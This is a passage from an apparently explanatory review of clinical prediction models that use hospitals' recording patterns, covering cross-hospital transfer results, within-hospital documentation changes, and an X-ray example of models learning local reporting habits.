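| One hospital | Later patients at that hospital | −0.0056 |
| One hospital | 204 other hospitals | +0.0011 |
| Many hospitals | Hospitals left out of training | −0.0040 |
| Many hospitals | The single hospital, earlier patients | −0.0054 |
| Many hospitals | The single hospital, later patients | −0.0038 |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance, but it became significant when each hospital, rather than each patient, counted equally. Trends in the measurements themselves were as useful at the other hospitals as at the original one.

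Models trained on data from many hospitals kept the benefit when used elsewhere, even after Pike cut their training set to the size of the single-hospital set. This suggests that variety in recording practices matters more than the number of patients, though the two groups of patients also differed in other ways.

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its models also use recording patterns, and when they were applied to new hospitals without further training, they chose treatments that scored better than the clinicians' choices. However, this doesn't show how much the recording patterns contributed, and models trained locally still did best.

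Habits can change within a hospital too. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of a rule that requires nurses to tick a box for every routine check. A missing entry might suggest that the patient was doing well before the rule, but might mean nothing afterward. When Pike randomly removed three-quarters of the measurements from the test records, the models that used recording patterns did worse than those that didn't. Retraining on similarly reduced records restored their advantage but made them less accurate on complete records.

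The cause of a difference between hospitals may be unclear even when the difference is obvious. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) warns that if two groups of patients differ in both their health and their care, researchers can mistake the effect of unequal care for a biological difference.

An image model can learn local documentation habits without being given a record of them. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zech and colleagues, whose X-ray models could identify the hospital an image came from and didn't consistently perform as well elsewhere. Suppose radiologists at one hospital mention 80% of enlarged hearts and those at another mention 30%, and an image from each hospital has an 80% chance of showing an enlarged heart. A model that recognizes the hospital and learns from both sets of reports would score the two images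 64% and 24%. At a third hospital, neither score would reliably predict whether the heart is enlarged or whether the local radiologists would mention it. An output that accurately estimates whether the finding is present could still work there, but one that predicts whether it is mentioned would need examples of that hospital's reports.
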